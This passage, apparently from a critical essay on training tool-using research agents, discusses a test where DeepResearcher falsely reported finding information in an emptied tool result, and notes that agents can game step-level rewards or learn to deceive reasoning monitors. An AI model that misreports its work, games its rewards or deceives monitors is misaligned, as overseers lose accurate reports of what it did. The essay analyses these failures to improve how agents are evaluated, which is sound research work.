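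In a more telling test, the researchers replaced the contents of a tool result with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on, while the agent trained with Proof-of-Use called the result unhelpful and tried another tool. The researchers say this contrast was consistent across questions, but they show only one example and give no rate. They also don't report how often DeepResearcher's final answers stayed the same when its evidence changed, which would be the best test of their claim.

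Ma and colleagues leave out code and mathematics tools because failures in these tools are usually visible. But a visible failure affects training only if the reward depends on it. A reward based only on the answer would also reinforce correct responses that ended with failed code, like those in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

Agents can still game a reward that scores their steps. An agent can learn to cite passages that look suitable, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to deceive a monitor of their reasoning. Once developers train an agent to pass an audit, its pass rate on that audit becomes weaker evidence of good tool use, so they should evaluate it with a different audit, preferably one that changes the tool results and checks whether the final answer changes with them.
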